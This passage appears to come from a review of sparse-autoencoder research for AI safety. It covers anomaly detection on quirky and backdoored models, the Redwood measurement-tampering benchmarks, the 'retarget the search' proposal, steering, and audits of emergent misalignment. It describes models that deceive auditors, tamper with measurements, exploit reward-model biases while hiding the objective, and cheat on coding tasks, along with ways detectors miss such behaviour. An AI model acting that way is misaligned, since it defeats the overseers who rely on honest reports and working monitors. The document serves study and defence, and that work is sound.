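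The second pattern is about 9,000 times less likely than the first, mostly because D is active. If D's label were "replaces a camera's output", an investigator would immediately know where to look, which they couldn't learn from a Mahalanobis distance.

The latents, however, can only make a difference easier to detect or understand. They can't add information, because the encoder computes them from the activation. The independence assumption is also often wrong. If D has absorbed A, then A switches off whenever D is active, so the score counts one event twice and comes to 9.4 instead of 7.1.

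The score also requires a firing rate for every latent. If a latent was never active on the trusted inputs, its measured rate is zero, and the score would be infinite the first time that latent fired. One way to avoid this is to count the latents that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted inputs.

### Tests on quirky models

Researchers at EleutherAI tested MAD on their quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and use a faulty rule for Bob. In their first experiments, an anomaly detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have reached this score just by detecting whether the prompt contained the word "Alice". For *mad research update*, the researchers therefore gave each character many names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions that used four of Alice's names, and tested them on hard questions with new names for both characters.

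On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87. A method that also used the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94, because Bob's questions formed a distinct group. This second setting is easier, but a detector meant to prevent a disaster has to flag the first anomaly, before there are others to compare it with.

The same group compared latents with raw activations in Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*. They used TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the latents in two ways. One was the count of active latents that had never been active on trusted inputs. The other was a Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between latents. The AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, were:

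| Detector | All ten tasks | Five arithmetic tasks | City populations | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.581 | 0.488 |
| Raw activations, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.491 | 0.541 |
| Latents, count of new ones | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.481 | 0.454 |
| Latents, simplified Mahalanobis | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.486 | 0.432 |

The latents gave no clear advantage. The averages for all ten tasks are misleading, because Llama had not properly learned Bob's faulty rule on three of them, which left little for a detector to find. On the other seven, all four detectors averaged between 0.84 and 0.86. Of those seven, they were nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks and close to chance on the other two. Across tasks and layers, scores from counting new latents had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, so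 the two methods succeeded and failed in the same places.

This was not an ideal test of latents. Johnston and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the original Llama model, before fine-tuning gave it the quirks, so the dictionaries may have lacked latents for the new behaviour. They also had autoencoders for only two layers, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*.

Three of the four detectors did slightly better when Alice and Bob would give the same answer than when they would disagree (0.747 versus 0.715 for the count of new latents), and the local outlier factor did about equally well in both cases. This result is more encouraging for MAD in general because it shows that the detectors were doing more than noticing wrong answers. They may still have been responding to Bob's names instead of to the faulty rule.

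EleutherAI found that detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall variation. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, even though Llama clearly behaved differently for Bob on some of the tasks where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave further work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

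### Unusual images

Latents did better in a test on image classifiers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on several layers of each classifier and calculated the average latent activations for each class of image. They then used cosine similarity to compare each new image's latents with the average for the class the classifier assigned it.

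The method detected images unlike those in the training classes with an average AUROC of 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best method without an autoencoder, a Mahalanobis distance. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the scores were almost equal, at 0.896 and 0.893. Some of the advantage probably came from using several layers. A nearest-neighbour method without an autoencoder improved even more when Karmacharya and colleagues gave it extra layers, although they report that their method still did better overall.

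The labels were also informative, since a vision-language model judged that the most active latents matched the content of familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones. But the experiment tested for unusual inputs rather than unusual processing. An X-ray is an unusual input for a classifier trained on everyday photographs, regardless of how the classifier processes it. The vault requires a detector that can distinguish two processes with the same output. Even on the easier problem of detecting unusual inputs, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images for the vision transformer also accepted 26.4 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

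### Comparing mechanisms more directly

A possible reason for the weak results is that active latents differ from active mechanisms, as Sharkey and colleagues argue. An active latent shows that something is present in the activations, but the model's parameters determine what happens to it. Two inputs could activate the same latents at one layer while the model computes their answers in different ways.

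Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that come closer to measuring the mechanism. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if they ablated each attention head, then looked for unusual patterns in these effects. On Mistral, when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this worked much better than using raw activations. With the local outlier factor, the detector scored 0.957 using the effects and 0.513 using the activations. But averaged over all tasks, the two did almost equally well, and simple ways of combining them didn't help.

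Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead compare inputs by the parameters they depend on. They make many slightly altered versions of the model's weights. For each version, they record the loss on every trusted input and the loss on the answer that the original model gave to the new input. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. A new input is suspicious if its loss has little correlation with the losses on the trusted inputs.

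The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. An attacker wants a backdoored model to perform normally when the trigger is absent. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on parameters that can change without affecting normal performance, and altering those parameters will change the loss on triggered inputs but not on trusted ones.

Keenan and colleagues report AUROC scores above 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models. This is much better than the results on quirky models, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Backdoors are useful for research because someone has deliberately given the model a second mechanism, but this may make them easier to detect than anomalies that arise on their own. The method also requires running many altered versions of the model, while a distance score needs activations from only one. The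 method's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on activations, which can sometimes be made to look normal even when the behaviour is not.

### Tampered measurements

The tests most similar to the vault example come from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all wrongly indicate success.

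One dataset represents the vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond object, and code written for a protector and a robber can change the list. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector's code makes the shine and description checks always succeed, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three checks pass. The model has to predict the measurements from the program, while the detector has to tell whether the diamond is still there.

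The other datasets contain stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, heavily edited texts, and computer functions that might pass their tests despite being wrong. In each dataset, only some of the untrusted examples involve tampering, and they aren't labeled.

Roger and colleagues tried two methods that are particularly relevant to MAD. The first trains a probe to separate trusted from untrusted examples in which every measurement looks good. The researchers hoped that the tampered examples would look least like the trusted ones. The second uses failed tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond but the printed description doesn't, something has probably interfered with a measurement. A probe trained to recognise such contradictions might also recognise tampering that fools every check.

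On the Python vault, four methods did better than simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained with the true answers. On the stories, the probe for contradictions did best but was far from perfect. A simpler probe, trained only on the trusted stories, tended to rank successful deceptions above real successes. On the computer functions, none of the new methods helped much. The models could barely predict the test results, and that dataset has no examples of failed tampering to learn from.

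None of these methods used sparse autoencoders, but the datasets would be good for comparing latents with raw activations. The programs record whether the diamond is really there, so researchers could also check whether the latents that triggered an alarm were related to the tampering.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Even a good detector could flag harmless behaviour. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations. Later a thief arrives, and the AI system stops the theft with a clever new defence. The diamond is now on camera for a different reason than in the trusted situations, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. ARC considered this a serious problem, because people want a capable system to find solutions they haven't thought of.

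A possible solution is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both sensors indicate that the diamond is there because it is. If a robber tampers with both, they still indicate that the diamond is there even though it is gone. The detector could therefore accept any new reason that affects both sensors through the diamond, and flag reasons that bypass it. This requires tracing the reasons for a prediction, which a distance score can't do.

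Latents can make false alarms more common. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 rare latents, each active on one input in 100,000, and the trusted set contains 1,000 inputs. About 99 per cent of these latents will never be active on the trusted set, but even a harmless new input will activate about one of them on average. Counting new latents is therefore not enough. A person or another model has to read their labels and decide which ones matter, which brings back much of the human judgment that MAD was supposed to avoid.

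Conversely, harmful behaviour may not involve a new mechanism. A deceptive model might always choose the action that best serves its goal, which would mean cooperating during training and stopping later. Christiano hoped that an explanation of the model's honest answers would not cover its later dishonest ones, even if the same parts of the model produced both. But if the explanation is that the model does whatever serves its goal, it covers the dishonest answers too.

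### When the dictionary misses the signal

In the worked example, the dictionary has a latent for D, but a dictionary may lack one if the unusual mechanism is rare. The detector can then use only the fact that B and C are active and A is not, which gives a score of 2.5 instead of 9.4. Exactly one of the three common latents is inactive on 24 per cent of trusted inputs, and all of those inputs also score 2.5, so the detector cannot distinguish the anomaly from ordinary variation.

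Lamsiyah and colleagues describe training methods that give rare concepts more weight, including specialised sampling of the data. These could help if researchers know roughly where to look, for example in code that controls cameras, but they are less useful for a mechanism nobody has anticipated.

Any signal the latents fail to capture remains in the reconstruction error, so a detector could monitor the error as well as the latents. The DeepMind study of harmful requests gives some reason to try this, since its probe generalised less well when it had only the reconstruction. The detectors of Johnston and colleagues and of Karmacharya and colleagues used only the latents.

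Measuring the size of the error alone probably wouldn't be enough. If a dictionary explains 65 per cent of the variance, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, the error is typically about 0.59 times as long as the activation, measured from the average activation. If an unknown mechanism then adds a perpendicular component one tenth as long as the activation, and no latent captures it, the error grows only to 0.60 times the activation's length. A Mahalanobis distance on the error might still detect the change if it lies in an unusual direction. But unlike an alarm from latent D, this alarm would have no label, so investigators would have to work out what had changed.

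## Retargeting a search

Eliciting latent knowledge and mechanistic anomaly detection would help people judge what an AI system is doing, but neither would change its goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed changing the goal directly, an approach he called "Just Retarget the Search". If people could find the process inside a system that searches for plans, and the place where that process reads its goal, they could write in a different goal.

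### The argument

The proposal depends on four premises:

1. Capable systems come to contain a general-purpose search process.
2. The search takes its goal as an input.
3. The goal is written in the system's own internal concepts.
4. Some of those concepts match human ones closely enough to serve as a good goal.

"Search" here means any process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. A route planner is a simple example because it works for any two places on the map. Wentworth expects training to favour such a process because one planner that handles many problems needs fewer parameters than a separate routine for each. He also points out that good planners split problems into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A planner that calls itself on smaller problems needs a new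 goal each time, so the goal has to be an input.

The match with human concepts comes from what Wentworth calls natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds learn many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. His example in *The Plan* (2025) is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty so quickly that soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict anything. A human, an alien and an AI would all have reason to use those three quantities. Wentworth hopes something similar holds for concepts such as "what the user intends".

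Researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal worth pursuing. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system pursues that goal rather than another that happened to score well in training. Retargeting would remove the inner problem and leave the outer one. Wentworth didn't consider retargeting robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to repeat the edit during training and would probably have to build the target from several of the system's concepts.

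### A maze solver with a goal slot

For example, an agent might start on square 3 of a five-square corridor, with cheese on square 1 and an exit on square 5. A simple planner gives the goal square a value of 1 and every other square 0.9 times the highest value next to it. The agent then steps to the neighbouring square with the higher value.

| Goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
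|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Exit | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

When the goal is cheese, the agent goes left. If we replace "cheese" with "exit" and leave the map and the planning rule unchanged, the rule fills in the second row and the agent goes right.

Whoever wrote this program knows where it stores the goal, but nobody knows this for a trained network. A sparse autoencoder would first have to supply the concept, a latent for "exit". It would then have to help locate the slot, which *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes as the thing that parametrises the search. This is harder, because a latent for cheese could be active when the network sees cheese, when it plans to pass the cheese, or when cheese is its goal. If the goal latent for cheese has strength a, and d_cheese and d_exit are the two writing directions,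 the edit is

h′ = h + a(d_exit − d_cheese)

This assumes that the search can use "exit" when it is written in that form. The network may use one direction to represent an exit in view and another to represent an exit as its goal.

Finally, researchers would need proof that the search reads the slot. An agent that goes right after the edit doesn't provide it, because three quite different edits would have that effect. They come apart in other situations:

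| Edit | Start on square 3 | Start on square 6, beyond the exit | Exit moves to square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen "go right" | Right | Right | Right |
| Make the cheese seem to be on square 5 | Right | Left | Right |
| Make the exit the goal | Right | Left | Left |

The first edit changes an action, the second a belief and the third a goal. Only the third is what Wentworth had in mind.

### Would training produce such a search?

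Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the proposal in the comments on Wentworth's post. He argued that a network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the outcome depends mostly on how it came up with those plans, so changing the goal used to choose between them may achieve little.

Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't work through a list of complete plans. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look first. In a maze, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, provides such an estimate for any destination. He thinks many useful shortcuts are similarly specific to an environment but not to a goal.

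Shah answered that a system with only one goal does not need general shortcuts. If the cheese were always at the left end of the corridor during training, "go left" would take less computation than any planner. But Wentworth had in mind a system that repeatedly calls a search routine on goals chosen along the way. He would replace only the goal of the outermost call, so the system could still choose subgoals that serve the new goal. Shah accepted that a network might learn such a design and that retargeting might work on it, but he still expected real systems to rely much more on skills tuned to their training.

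Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether a human adult could be retargeted. Wentworth described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Because people take on arbitrary goals all the time, he thinks someone with full access to an adult's brain could retarget that person, though the result would be very unlike a normal human. Shah thought this was not possible. The example supports Wentworth's view that people have a flexible planner, but it is weaker evidence about the outermost goal. Someone who finds housing for 13 people presumably does it for another reason, such as a salary or a friendship, and whatever makes them accept the task may be far from where the task enters the planner.

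Another reader of the post worried that a retargeted AI might pursue human values much less skilfully than its rivals pursue their original goals. The chess program Stockfish could in principle search for any outcome, but the shortcuts that make it strong estimate the chance of winning. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A third reader replied that such an AI might still do well enough if developers retargeted every relevant system, but interpretability alone can't bring about that much coordination.

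Part of the dispute is over what "search" means. *Searching for Search* (2022) acknowledges that researchers have clear examples of search algorithms but no good account of what they all have in common, or of which ones a network is likely to learn. Experiments on small networks have made the question more concrete.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Using three distances in the maze, including the distance between the cheese and the corner, the researchers could predict which it would do with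 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values where the cheese was. When the researchers changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at that depth, setting it to 5.5 in one of those eleven channels, the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

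The edits gave only partial control over the network. Mini and colleagues measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step of the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had those probabilities, the network would complete a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3 per cent of the time with the first edit and 2.6 per cent with the second, although it could also reach the target after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

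By the test in the corridor example, this edit seems more like giving the network a false belief than a new goal. The channels seem to represent the position of the cheese, and the edited network behaves as though the cheese were somewhere else. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did nothing.

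The pull towards the corner remained a separate influence. It was harder to steer the network to targets far from its usual path to the corner, and adding a "top-right vector" strengthened the pull, but subtracting the vector didn't weaken it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals which depend on context, and that it represents them redundantly. Even this small network therefore has no single part that controls where it goes. The experiment also doesn't show that the network searches, since a network that had only learned to drift towards a marked spot might respond in the same way.

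### Looking ahead in chess

Chess gives better evidence of planning. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program, so that it chooses a move in a single pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

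The network processes each square of the board like a token, so the researchers could patch activations one square at a time. They counted both sides' moves, so the player's next move after the first is the third. Patching the square where that third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one layer, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most important unrelated square reduced them by 0.55 on average. One attention head often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing a single number in this head cut the log odds by over 1.5. A probe also predicted the third move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

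*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies greatly with the position.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a serious complication when they worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output did not, even though the look-ahead worked normally. Most of these solutions began with a check or a capture and involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the correct move higher than the chosen one 97 per cent of the time.

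The researchers suspected that late layers bias the network towards safe play. When they steered the network away from concepts such as king safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. So a network can contain a working search whose answer it doesn't use. Even if someone retargeted such a search perfectly, later layers might discard the result, just as they discard winning sacrifices.

None of this work identified where the network stores the aim of winning. Since that aim never varied in training, the network may have no separate representation of it, as Shah's objection would suggest.

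### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the game well despite having no built-in planner. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would step there and which way, if any, it would next push a box off that square.

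Together, the predictions formed a map of the agent's plan. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent dropped some routes that turned out to be blocked. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. When applied in the last layer, this made the agent take the long route itself in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box along it in 80.6 per cent. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. In every successful case the agent still solved the level, so the edits changed how it reached its goal without changing the goal.

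Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the planning mechanism in another network of the same design. The network stores its plan in channels that each represent movement in one direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that didn't seem to hold plans. They also found weights that extend a path one square at a time. If the path reaches a wall, the same weights carry a negative signal back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route replace it. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 one.

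This is clearly a search, and it nearly has a slot, because its backward half starts from the targets and a few channels mostly hold the targets' locations. Writing a false target into those channels might well redirect the boxes. But this would again change the network's representation of where the targets are, and the network would still search for ways to put boxes on targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues did not need an autoencoder because the network's own channels were already easy to interpret. Editing those channels redirected the agent more reliably than editing along probe directions. Autoencoders were more useful in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), which studied small transformers that receive a maze as text. Earlier attempts to edit the model's representation of the maze along probe directions had mostly failed. The autoencoder separated the latents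 for individual connections between squares from a feature for semicolons, which an edit along a probe direction would also have changed. A retargeting edit would require this kind of clean separation, although these latents represent the maze and not the goal.

### Planned words

The closest thing to a retargeted search in a language model is an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit" and added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

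This passes part of the corridor test, because the edit changed the ending and the model wrote new words leading up to it. In Wentworth's terms, though, the planned word is the goal of an inner call, which lasts one line and serves the larger task of writing a poem. Nobody has shown a comparable edit to whatever makes the model write the poem.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the same ability in open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in their 2026 study of latent planning. In the models that planned, a feature for an upcoming word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability grew with model size. When writing couplets, the models often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. The models they tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

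### Writing a concept in

Someone who had found the slot would still have to write a concept into it, and steering experiments show how well latents do this. Templeton and colleagues fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value and left the reconstruction error unchanged. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of its usual answer that it is an AI without a body.

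Riggs predicted in 2023 that directions from a dictionary would generalise better than directions computed from examples. Conmy and Nanda compared the two on GPT-2 XL in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. An earlier method had made the model angrier by adding the activations for "Anger" minus those for "Calm". Using a single anger latent instead produced more angry text for the same damage to the model's general predictions. They also tested a vector that made the model talk about weddings. A replacement built from the obvious wedding latents did notably worse, but removing latents for blank spaces from the original vector improved it.

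Latents did badly in a larger comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which steered two Gemma 2 models towards hundreds of concepts. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The total was the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them gave a total of zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89. Among methods that edit activations, steering with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept averaged 0.24, and steering with latents averaged 0.17. The concepts came from the latents' own labels, which should have favoured the latents.

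The labels may have been the problem, however. Most described the text that activates a latent, not its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored each latent by its effect on the output and discarded those with low scores. Steering with the rest worked two to three times as well, which made latents competitive with methods that train on labelled examples. This closes much of the gap for anyone who can choose among latents, but someone who needs a particular concept may find its latent was discarded.

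CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering with differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two results come from different layers, 20 and 25, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. But like the probing experiments on harmful requests, the comparison gives little reason to prefer latents when people already know which concept they want and have examples of it.

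### An output or a goal

Even perfect steering scores wouldn't show that steering had changed a model's goal. Models are scored on the text they produce in all these benchmarks, and a constant push towards certain words can produce the right text. Golden Gate Claude's habit of bringing up the bridge is what we would expect from strengthening "go right" in the corridor. A model with the goal of getting people to visit the bridge might not mention it at first, and might instead ask where the user lives, check the train times and change its plan if the trains weren't running.

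A better test would therefore give an edited agent tasks in which the new goal requires unfamiliar or even opposite actions, as when the exit moves to the other end of the corridor. It would also check that the old goal was gone. The maze network's persistent tendency to head towards the corner shows why this matters, since an agent could pursue its new target in most tests but return to the old one when the two are far apart. An edit could also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the patching illusion, and might then fail in new conditions.

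The choice of concept raises a separate difficulty. A latent for a bridge is easy to check against pictures and text, but "what the user intends" has no such plain examples in the cases that matter most. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that a system may well have only fuzzy concepts for the things people care about if its training never required precise ones. Ordinary use might not reveal this, but a thorough search for the plan that best satisfies a fuzzy concept could, because the best-scoring plan may fit the system's version of the concept and not ours.

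A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different design has less reason to learn them, even if the concept of energy is natural. Wentworth had partly anticipated this objection when he originally guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still the last step of his plan, but he was researching natural abstraction, which he considers the main bottleneck. He described the next step in that research as "wide open".

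## Finding hidden goals and unexpected concepts

An auditor often doesn't know which concept to look for, unlike someone who wants to know where a diamond is or to point a planner at an exit. If a model has picked up a goal that its developers never intended, the auditor has to think of that goal before looking for it.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts the researcher didn't specify in advance. In the tasks where latents had done badly, such as probing and steering, the researcher chooses a concept like "harmful intent" or "anger", and the method has to detect or produce it. In the successful cases, the researcher uses the method to discover the concept. For example, Anthropic researchers studying rhyming couplets looked at what was active at the end of the first line and found "rabbit". An unknown concept can also be an ordinary one whose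 role the researcher hasn't recognized. A researcher may not know, for instance, that surprise makes people click on headlines.

### Why a dictionary helps with discovery

Peng and colleagues describe a study of what makes headlines popular. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that each represented a piece of text, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method needed engagement figures, but unlike a probe, it didn't need labelled examples of any concept. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful.

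Discovery can also work with unreliable latents. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it may still correlate with clicks strongly enough to suggest that the topic is related to clicks. Researchers can then label every protest headline by other means and test the hypothesis directly. Absorption does more harm to a monitor that relies on the latent, because the monitor doesn't have this second step. A concept with no latent is a problem for both discovery and monitoring.

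The same approach can compare two collections of text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 latents were active anywhere in it. They then subtracted each latent's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. If a latent for clarifying questions is active in 30 per cent of one model's answers and 10 per cent of another's, the difference is 20 percentage points. One language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checked those hypotheses against the texts.

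In a comparison of ten models' answers to 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than the others. The comparisons between several models used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods in which a language model read the answers directly used 25 and 28 million. The other comparisons used roughly half as many tokens as the direct-reading methods.

Jiang and colleagues also hid ten invented texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found these combinations using latents. A language model asked to look for correlations found them only in some runs, depending on how the texts were shuffled. The researchers also used latents to help find specially formatted maths prompts in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. The format made the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

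These latents belong to Llama, which only reads the text, so they show nothing about Grok-4's internals. Such a comparison would miss a goal that leaves no trace in a model's answers. To find such a goal, researchers have to compare the model's own activations.

### A persona strengthened by fine-tuning

OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to explain emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) only on insecure code or bad advice about one subject may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

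In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the search had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of GPT-4o.
2. They measured each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
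4. They looked at the texts that activated these ten and worked out what they represented.

The researchers labeled the latents last, so they didn't have to guess in advance which concepts they would find. The latent with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others were active on sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Subtracting these latents' directions made the misaligned models behave better.

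Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, so the model also picks up that character's other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with persona directions extracted before any misaligned fine-tuning.

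The toxic persona latent could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

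OpenAI's finding holds in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared latents in four open models before and after fine-tuning. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while latents related to safety and to being an assistant became less active. Steering with a single latent could make as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

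Another replication, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, included a model trained on *good* medical advice. In Llama, many of the misalignment latents also became more active after this training, though less than after bad advice. A monitor that flagged any increase would therefore flag harmless training too. Removing ten of these latents from a single layer considerably reduced misaligned answers in both Llama and Qwen but did not eliminate them.

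Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew what had gone wrong, had prompts that reliably showed it, and could compare the model with a version from just before a short round of fine-tuning. To rely less on this knowledge, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading the list would probably have noticed them. They didn't test whether someone who didn't know the bad behaviour could work out which of the 100 mattered.

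### The auditing game

Anthropic's auditing game tested a harder case in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it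 was doing so. Its objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

An auditor therefore has to find what connects a model's odd habits, as well as the habits themselves. Adding chocolate to an omelette and leaving out medical advice seem unrelated until the auditor discovers that the model has learned that reward models mistakenly favor both.

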